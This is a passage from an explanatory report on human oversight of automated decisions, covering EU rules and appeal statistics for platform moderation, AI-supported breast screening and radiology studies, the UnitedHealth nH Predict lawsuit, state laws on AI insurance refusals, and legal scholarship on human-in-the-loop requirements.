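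These bodies also hear disputes about lost advertising income and about flagged posts that a platform left online, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Someone who reported the student's video as illegal could therefore challenge a decision to leave it online.

### How much the software decides

When platforms explain a moderation decision to a user, they must also send the explanation to a public database. They sent 3.8 billion explanations in a recent six-month period and marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The database covers online shops as well as social media.

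The figures for individual platforms are hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million decisions by eight large social media platforms in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, yet reported making practically all its decisions on the day the content appeared, which the researchers find implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their own transparency reports described extensive automation. The 43% therefore depends partly on how each platform labels its decisions.

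The platforms also report how well their software works. Facebook gave its accuracy as 100% after rounding, but software that never flagged anything would also be very accurate, because nearly all posts are harmless. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Facebook's precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, was 96%. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches, was only 52%. If 4% of the 172 million actions that Facebook reported taking on its own initiative were wrong, that would be about 7 million mistakes in six months. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, so the platforms are probably not all measuring the same thing.

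Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the Digital Services Act's first two years and won 30% of these appeals, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, and publishes its own figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its first report, for November 2024 to August 2025, showed that it had overturned over three-quarters of the decisions, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

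Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that this figure includes cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. A default ruling shows that the platform didn't cooperate, not that its decision was wrong. The 30% also can't be applied to decisions that nobody appealed, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

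It is also hard to tell how carefully people review complaints. The act requires platforms to publish the median time they take to decide a complaint, which includes time in the queue. They don't have to publish how long a reviewer spends on each case.

### Where EU law puts the person

No EU law requires a person to approve every removal. Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to closing someone's account, which can affect them significantly. But the Digital Services Act is usually read as authorising automated moderation and providing safeguards, which would bring it under one of the exceptions to Article 22. That reading is reasonable, though the act regulates these decisions without expressly authorising them. The AI Act's human-oversight duty doesn't apply, because moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses.

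Three other rules do mention people:

| Rule | When a person takes part | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | After a complaint | Supervises the decision, which may not be solely automated |
| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | After a user disputes a block or removal | Reviews the decision |
| Terrorist-content regulation, Article 5(3) | When a platform uses technical tools to find or remove such content | Oversees the tools and verifies their results |

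The copyright rule addresses a weakness of fingerprint matching. The software can recognise the broadcaster's 20 seconds in the student's video, but it can't determine whether the law allows her to quote them to criticise the group. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 partly because of its safeguards for users. It added that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression, so a platform can't excuse a bad filter by offering human review afterwards.

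Platforms must remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from the authorities. They may use software or staff to find such content themselves, but if they use software, they need human oversight and verification to protect lawful material. The regulation doesn't say whether a person must review the content before the platform removes it. Critics fear that its broad definition of terrorist content and short deadline push platforms to remove too much. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has warned that such moderation can disproportionately affect particular religious and ethnic groups.

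The meaning of Article 20(6) is less clear. In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that a person doesn't have to read every complaint. The article requires decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and the act's preamble applies human review to complaint-handling systems rather than to complaints. The copyright rule supports their reading because it shows that EU legislators knew how to require human review of individual decisions.

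But Article 20(6) also bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. If software rejects the student's complaint and no one sees it, the decision seems to be solely automated, even if a manager supervises the software in general, because that manager played no part in her case. The wording therefore seems to favour some human involvement in each complaint, even if it doesn't require a full review.

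Griffin and Stallman also have practical reasons for their reading. Platforms outsource much of the work to poorly paid moderators with demanding quotas, and the act doesn't regulate their pay or working conditions. More complaints would probably mean more rubber-stamping. Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts who study representative samples of decisions and correct the software. But they think people who lose their accounts should be able to talk to a person.

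Human rights law gives some support to that exception. The act requires platforms to enforce their rules proportionately, and the European Court of Human Rights considers the fairness of the procedure when it judges whether a restriction on speech was proportionate. The case for a qualified reviewer is therefore stronger for a closed account than for a hidden comment. The court also considers a company's size when deciding the company's duties, so Meta can be expected to do more than a small hobby forum.

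Some evidence suggests that moderators prevent mistakes. When platforms had fewer moderators during the COVID-19 pandemic and relied more on software, wrongful removals and appeals increased, according to the Commission's impact assessment for the act. But software also creates work for moderators. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues found in 2019 that Reddit's volunteer moderators worked more efficiently with a rule-based filter, but then had to correct its mistakes and answer the complaints these caused. Bainbridge had described much the same problem in industrial plants.

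### The American approach

American federal law mostly leaves moderation choices to the platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the platforms remove in good faith. It doesn't require platforms to give reasons, hear appeals or employ human moderators.

The First Amendment may limit how much more states can require. A 2021 Texas law required large platforms to let users appeal removals, and also limited what platforms could remove. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenge to the law back to a lower court, but indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected speech. Congress has made narrower rules, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025. It gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent,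 but doesn't require a person to review the request.

A platform can therefore change its arrangement at any time. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would rely less on automated removal in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes progress in reducing mistakes there and more targeted use of automation. It also reports that Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram worldwide that quarter, which could still be over a billion. If Meta returned to heavier automation, an American user whose post it removed would have only whatever appeal Meta chose to offer.

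### The same comments, judged three ways

Human review can correct the software only if there is some agreement about what counts as a mistake. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compares how software, professional moderators and ordinary users judged the same ten comments on AOL, an American news site, using data from OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections. Two comments involved violence, two hate speech, two sexual content, two personal attacks and two the exposure of private information. In an online survey, 863 registered users made 8,588 decisions about the comments.

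| Who judged | Share published | What "publish" meant |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | Show the comment now and have a moderator check it |
| Professional moderators | 50% | Approve the comment for good |
| Users | 66% | Leave the comment on the site |

The professionals were on the loop for comments that the software published and in the loop for those it held back. They disagreed with the software about four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech. Of the users, 523 agreed more often with the software, 118 more often with the professionals, and 222 equally often with both.

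It would be a mistake to conclude that the software understands the community better. Users and software agreed on 65% of decisions, but because both published most comments, they would have agreed on

0.66 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 56%

by chance. The software could also afford to be lenient, since a professional would check whatever it published. Barnoy warns against treating either the software's closeness to users or the professionals' verdicts as proof of good judgement.

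When users chose to leave a comment up, 38% of the time they said it wasn't toxic, and 35% of the time they said it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. In the latter cases, they may have seen the same problem as the professionals but set a higher threshold for removal. Ten comments are too few to show how people judge hate speech in general, and users saw them without the surrounding conversation. OpenWeb ran the survey and paid some of the research expenses.

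If thresholds differ this much, an appeal may succeed because the second reviewer is more tolerant than the first, even if nobody made a factual error. By the European Commission's count, platforms make 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms of service, where words such as "hateful" leave room for disagreement.

### Is review on complaint enough?

The main argument for involving people only on appeal is volume. Griffin and Stallman note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, while Facebook had about 15,000 moderators worldwide. A workforce of that size, reviewing only YouTube's removals for 60 seven-hour days, would have about 19 seconds for each. Many of the comments were probably obvious spam, and having a person review each one for 19 seconds would add little.

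Volume is a weaker objection to having a person read each complaint. Griffin and Stallman quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who thinks that even the appealed decisions would overwhelm any practical workforce. But the EU's 165 million appeals come to about 82 million a year across all platforms. Fifteen thousand people working 240 seven-hour days a year could spend about 18 minutes on each. The actual time would be shorter, because reviewers would need to cover many languages and a promise of human review would attract more complaints. Even if complaints tripled, reviewers would have about six minutes for each.

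Even if a person read every complaint, most mistakes would remain uncorrected. Users appealed only about 1% of platforms' decisions over those two years, assuming platforms made decisions at the database's recent rate throughout. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 4% of the removals, or 40,000, are wrong. If users appeal 1% of the removals and win 30% of those appeals, the platform restores 3,000 posts and 37,000 wrongful removals stand.

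People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of the million posts come from people who know their rights and appeal 1.8% of removals, and the other half from people who appeal 0.2%. With the same success rate, the first group gets 2,700 posts back and the second gets 300, even though the software made mistakes equally often in both groups. If the platform then retrains its software on successful appeals, the software will learn mostly from the first group's cases.

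These rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Some users don't know they can appeal, can't write well in the language of the form, or don't want to draw attention to themselves. MLex reports that Appeals Centre Europe has criticised platforms for doing too little to tell users about outside review. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the software makes more mistakes in some languages. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram reported the software's accuracy in all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

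Even a successful appeal may come too late, for example if the student's video was about an election and is restored three weeks after the vote. The European Court of Human Rights made the same point about newspapers in 1991, calling news "a perishable commodity". The European Media Freedom Act now requires very large platforms to give news organisations their reasons, and normally 24 hours to reply, before restricting content under the platforms' own terms. This rule does not cover the student, who gets the reasons only after her video has been removed.

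Waiting for human review can also do harm, because a threat or a stolen intimate photo may reach thousands of people while it sits in a queue. It makes sense to let software remove exact copies of material that people have already judged illegal, and to have a person review the case before a platform closes a long-standing account that poses no immediate danger. Someone who sells through that account could lose their income overnight, as Uber's drivers did, while a day's delay would usually do the platform little harm.

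For everything in between, the expert-reviewed samples that Griffin and Stallman propose would catch mistakes that nobody complains about. If 4% of removals were wrongful, reviewers would find about 40 mistakes in a random sample of 1,000, whether or not the affected users knew how to appeal. But the student would get her video back only if it were in the sample, or if the platform searched for other posts removed because of the same fault.

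## Medicine: doctors, image-reading software and insurance refusals

In breast screening, a person reads every scan before the clinic decides whether to call a woman back, whereas online moderators see only a small share of the posts that platforms remove. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Nearly all the women screened are healthy and breast radiologists are scarce, so Swedish researchers tested whether software could choose which scans need a second reader.

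### One reader or two

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This is a milder form of deferral than at the loan desk, because the software never cleared a woman by itself.

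In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported how many cancers each arrangement found and how much work it took. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026) then counted "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

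| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened than in the control group, with 44% fewer readings. They called back about the same number of healthy women (772, compared with 765).

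The result for interval cancers is less certain. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the new arrangement was at most 20% worse, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did rise significantly. It was

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

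with AI and 73.8% without. But radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have surfaced later, or that would never have harmed anyone. Most of the extra cancers were small but invasive, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes as a sign of real benefit. The next screening rounds could help settle the matter, because if the AI group's cancers were simply found early, the control group should now have more left to find. Two years is also too short to show whether fewer women die.

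MASAI tested the score and the marks together, so it can't show which of them helped. It also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. The cut-off is another open question. When researchers ran two versions of Transpara on Norwegian scans, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer one gave it to 94%. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are the hardest to catch, so more than half of these would still get a single reader under MASAI's rule.

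In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the software could then send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither had picked it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than conventional reading. It keeps the radiologists' judgement independent but doesn't reduce the amount they have to read. Clinics short of staff will probably prefer the MASAI arrangement, which, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun to adopt.

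### Radiologists who see a prediction

Giving a radiologist a good prediction does not guarantee a better diagnosis. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Few of these conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

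The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Those who saw its estimates moved about 18% of the way towards them, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4% longer. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

The flat average conceals gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. A person who combined the two sources correctly would never do worse on average for having more information. Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes, which they express in a formula for the radiologist's final odds:

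log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds).

The first mistake is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", the reverse of automation bias. The second is that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a result that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If it has only reacted to the same shadow, the chance should stay at 20%. A radiologist who weighs the evidence as the formula describes would say about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

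Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". The software would decide the cases in which it is confident, and a radiologist would decide most of the others without seeing the software's estimate. Even if missing a condition were extremely serious, radiologists would be needed in only about half of cases.

This division of labour is a calculation from the experiment's data, and no clinic has tried it. The AI dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, whereas Transpara shows radiologists where to look. Results also varied among participants, 48% of whom improved with the AI. A follow-up analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. Training might therefore recover some of the loss. The experiment is better evidence against showing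 radiologists only a probability than against showing them any AI output.

Radiologists also change how they use software over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or started checking less carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patients' death rate. That is reassuring, but the death rate is a crude measure of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

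Trials of language models in diagnosis have produced a similar puzzle. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 American doctors work through written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those with their usual reference works scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. In 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues tried a more structured arrangement with 70 doctors, in which the doctor and a model each gave an opinion and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. These doctors scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources and 90% for the model alone. The structure evidently helped, but the doctors still did not improve on the model's score. Written cases favour the model, however, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts matter.

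### How a prediction becomes a refusal

An insurer's doctor usually decides on coverage without examining the patient. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run. These plans cover "post-acute" care, such as a nursing home stay after an operation, but the company can stop paying during the stay.

UnitedHealth, the largest of these companies, owns a program called nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a woman with a broken hip. If that is the median for similar patients, half of them need longer. The figure is harmless as a planning aid, but if the insurer's staff treat it as a limit, those patients will lose their cover too early. According to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's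 *Minnesota judge*, managers set staff the goal of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay.

Simple rules can have the same effect. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for tests not on its approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and that its doctors then signed the refusals in batches. A doctor was in the loop for every refusal, but the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 claims they refused in two months. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

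Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. The UnitedHealth case began in November 2023 and is named after Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care, appeals on his behalf failed, and he has since died.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement, that employees had to follow it or risk dismissal, and that patients won over 90% of their appeals. The plaintiffs also allege that the company answered successful appeals with a new refusal. As with appeals against online platforms, that success rate can't be applied to refusals that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth Group denies all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).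 Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state rules on the same subject. The two remaining claims rest on the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. The court can therefore examine who actually made the decisions without deciding what Medicare should have covered. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs base their theory of damages on the same promise, arguing that members overpaid because they did not get the review by clinicians they were paying for.

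Answering that question requires the kind of evidence that Uber failed to give the Amsterdam court. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its policies on these claims, analyses of nH Predict, and the performance reviews and pay of the staff and doctors involved, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The reviews and pay records could show whether staff were penalized for overriding the prediction. Some of the documents date back to 2017, two years before the company began using the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare refusals before and after. A Senate subcommittee had already found that the company's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes at the company could also have raised the rate.

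No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true or allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected members. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request that permission and set a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Both dates may be postponed, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 extended an earlier deadline and required the parties to propose new dates for the rest.

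### Laws that reserve the refusal for a clinician

California responded to such cases with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. The act lets insurers use software to review requests for care, but the software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. Only a licensed physician or another clinician competent in the relevant field may refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Several other states have since passed similar laws.

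| Law | In force from | Rule on refusals for lack of medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A qualified clinician must decide |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make the refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually, using independent judgement |

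These rules still let insurers approve care automatically. This makes sense, because a mistaken refusal can prevent a patient from recovering, which is worse than an insurer losing money on a mistaken approval.

The wording of these laws matters if a doctor signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds. In Nebraska, an insurer could argue that the signature means AI was not the sole basis for the refusal, much as a bank might add a clerk to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. A signature alone is less likely to satisfy Arizona's rule, because a doctor who signs refusals in a batch has not reviewed any of them individually. Texas has the strictest rule, and an insurer there may have to show that its doctors reached the refusal without the software's recommendation. None of the four laws sets a minimum time for review.

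State laws such as SB 1120 also leave out many patients. Federal law largely exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay for their workers' care themselves. It also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California.

Since January 2024, federal rules specific to Medicare Advantage have required plans to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a refusal before issuing it. The agency that runs Medicare added that a plan may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end the stay on the prediction alone. In April 2025, the agency decided not to adopt further rules on AI that it had proposed the year before.

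In January 2026 the agency began its own AI-assisted reviews of care through WISeR, a programme in six states. Private companies use AI to help check requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, the part that the government runs directly. A clinician must make every refusal, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to hire clinicians who agree with their software.

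### Who answers for the doctor's decision

A doctor owes a professional duty to the patient, whatever the hospital's software recommends. In an American malpractice suit, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused harm. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation can't simply blame the software, because a competent colleague might have noticed the error. Overriding a good recommendation is also risky, because it leaves a record that the patient's lawyer can show to the jury. Once most radiologists use image-reading software, a radiologist who works without it may have to explain why.

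In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when told that an AI had flagged the bleeding, compared with 50% when told that the AI had missed it too. Real juries hear experts and deliberate, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts, but radiologists still have reason to worry about ignoring a flag.

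That worry could push doctors towards reporting whatever the software flags. Agarwal and colleagues found that their data did not fit a pattern in which radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's was higher but refused to lower them when it was lower. However, the radiologists could not be sued over their readings in the experiment. In a clinic, they might be less willing to rule out a condition based on the AI's confident prediction that it was absent, although the AI helped them most when it made such predictions.

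The duty differs in insurance because a medical director who refuses payment is usually not treating the patient. This makes an ordinary malpractice claim difficult and is one reason the Lokken case depends on a contract.

Under device law, unlike the law in the other settings, it matters whether the clinician can check the software's reasons. A 2016 American statute says that software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. These include that it must not analyse medical images and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the test results and guidelines behind the suggestion may qualify. Transpara can't, however well it shows the basis for its results, because it reads images.

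Whether software qualifies for the exemption depends on its design and intended use. The antibiotic program stays exempt even if a hurried doctor accepts every suggestion, although the exemption assumes that doctors will use their own judgment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, partly addressed this problem in 2022 by saying that software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because doctors would not have time to review its reasoning. In January 2026 it relaxed its approach to some programs that offer a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

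Software that an insurer uses only to decide what to pay for generally falls outside the FDA's medical device rules, because its purpose is not to diagnose or treat anyone. An insurer doesn't have to show the FDA how often a program is wrong before using it to predict when a patient should leave a nursing home. By contrast, Transpara needed FDA clearance before American clinics could use it to mark suspicious spots for radiologists.

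## Legal debates over decisions shared by people and machines

American device law exempts some medical software only if a clinician can check its reasons, whereas the test under European data protection law is whether a person really influenced the decision. Such differences may arise because laws involve people in decisions to meet different needs. The Swedish legal scholars Therese Enarsson, Lena Enqvist and Markus Naarttijärvi explored this in *Approaching the human in the loop* (2022), which compares policing, social welfare and online moderation.

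Police powers usually depend on suspicion of a particular person, so an officer has to judge whether the facts justify a search or an arrest. Welfare law gives officials discretion, and administrative law requires them to look into the claimant's circumstances and justify their decisions. Platforms are mostly private companies without such duties. They need people to review posts because whether a post is lawful often depends on context that software misses, such as whether a violent clip is propaganda or news, and because a wrongful removal restricts someone's speech.

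Enarsson and colleagues want lawyers to analyse each setting separately instead of relying on one general rule. Suppose a legislature required a qualified person to confirm every automated recommendation. A police officer could confirm a face match without independently suspecting the person, a welfare official could confirm a refusal without hearing the claimant, and a large platform could not comply at all. A looser rule that platforms could follow, requiring human review only after a complaint, would let police arrest people before anyone checked the match. A general rule can still set a minimum, as Article 22 of the GDPR has done for both loan applicants and Uber drivers.

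All three scholars belong to *HYDE*, a research project on these systems at Umeå University. The project reports that courts increasingly find the systems lacking in transparency, legality and proportionality. Adding a person does not solve all of these problems. In a separate article on "black box policing", Naarttijärvi argues that opaque tools make it harder to foresee how police will use their powers. An officer who reviews each match can't change that, because the public still doesn't know what the software will flag.

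### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight that policies expect of them. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 23 are laws or bills. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, but a token reviewer is enough to get around that restriction. Some stress that staff are free to depart from the software, which helps only if staff know when to do so. Some require human involvement to be "meaningful", which requires staff to judge the software's output well.

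Green warns that an agency that could not defend a faulty tool used alone can still promise that an official will check every result, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* suggests that this promise appeals to lawyers because human oversight is easy to introduce and observe, but warns that such oversight risks becoming an "empty procedural shell".

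The Polish job centres fit Green's account well, but the hotline workers in Allegheny County and the reviewers of air passenger matches don't. These workers and reviewers caught many of the software's errors because they could look at information beyond its output. Green's claim is strongest for reviewers who have little time and see only the score.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative to banning government algorithms or letting them decide alone. The main check would come before an agency starts using a tool. For example, a city that wants software to pick which benefit claims its staff investigate for fraud would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits this decision. It would also have to show evidence that the software improves the staff's decisions and that the staff can oversee it effectively. The city could not use software that is untrustworthy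 or violates fundamental rights, no matter who checks the results. The city would then publish its case and wait for public review and approval.

For good evidence that review reduces errors, the city would need about 3,200 cases with review and 3,200 without, and it would have to know the correct decision in each. That many cases would give it an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drop in wrong decisions from 10% to 8%. A national agency could manage a test of this size, but a small city might have to rely on tests from places where staff have different caseloads.

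Public approval is not a sufficient safeguard either, since voters may accept a tool that harms an unpopular group. A test before launch can't show whether reviewers will still be attentive two years later. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* therefore argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. This seems a necessary addition to Green's proposal.

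### Regulating the whole arrangement

Green focuses on whether an agency should use a tool, while Crootof and colleagues focus on how to regulate decisions that people and software share. They take no position on whether a person or software should decide, partly because they disagree among themselves. Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. But they all agree that lawmakers should avoid the MABA-MABA trap of adding a person to fix a machine's weaknesses.

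Crootof and colleagues also point out that law already shapes how people and machines are combined, often by accident. Liability rules, for example, can encourage a company to keep a person involved. They argue that lawmakers should decide what the person is for, then regulate the technology, the person's working conditions and the organisation around them.

Legal scholars who study human-in-the-loop systems use railways and nuclear reactors as two of their models. Regulators in both industries don't assume that a conscientious operator can cope with any design, so they regulate the design too. American safety rules for train control require designers to give operators active tasks, feedback on what the automation is doing, and advance warning when they need to act. At nuclear plants, the rules cover the design of the control room, the number of operators on a shift, and the operators' licences,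 training and working hours.

Applying the same approach to police face searches would mean setting rules on which images are good enough to search, what the second examiner sees, what the detective receives with the lead, and who can release someone after a mistake. Several of these rules could have prevented or shortened Robert Williams's detention in Detroit, which was not caused by having too few people involved. Crootof and colleagues also use face recognition to show how to regulate better, and they use the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final act improved on that draft in at least one respect, by requiring deployers to give overseers training and authority.

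The comparison with railways and reactors is limited because their regulators deal with relatively few operators, while scoring software has thousands of deployers. Its errors are also harder to notice than a crash, since a wrongly refused borrower may never find out. Regulators would therefore have to require tests that reveal errors, and keep the most detailed rules for decisions that justify the expense.

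### Allowing only tools that beat people

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues describe how people become complacent or too deferential when a system is usually right. They conclude that, except in special circumstances, high-stakes decisions should involve an algorithmic tool only if it is significantly better than people at the task, or at the part of the task it performs.

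Suppose officials working alone get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. They receive a tool that gets 120 wrong, and after some months they catch only 10% of its errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct answers. That leaves

120 − 12 + 9 = 117 errors,

which is worse than before. If the tool got only 30 cases wrong, the same inattentive officials would leave about 37 errors. Their complacency would matter much less because there would be few errors to miss.

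The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues poses a problem for this view. When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, so a strict version of the rule would exclude some of the most useful tools. But most experiments are too short for people to become complacent, as may have happened with the radiologists who came to reject fewer of the blood-clot software's flags.

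Zerilli and colleagues prefer a solution that avoids part of the problem. They would give software the parts of a job that it does very well and leave the rest to people, changing the division over time if necessary. For example, a tool that is excellent at reading payslips could help a loan officer who is better at judging an unusual career.

In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Orly Lobel (2024) argues that lawmakers have it backwards when they insist more strongly on a human as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Higher stakes make mistakes by both humans and machines more harmful, so they are not by themselves a reason to prefer a human. But they also give the person affected a stronger claim to a hearing, which evidence about accuracy doesn't address.

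### Who should answer for a mistake

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only to rubber-stamp decisions that are otherwise automated. Wagner's examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger data, and social media moderation. Wagner argues that the law usually treats either the human or the machine as the one in control. When a person takes part, rules on automated decisions then don't apply, and rules on human decisions assume control that the person never had. European courts have since narrowed this gap. In the SCHUFA case, the court looked at how much a score influenced the decision, and in the Uber case, the court demanded evidence of what reviewers did.

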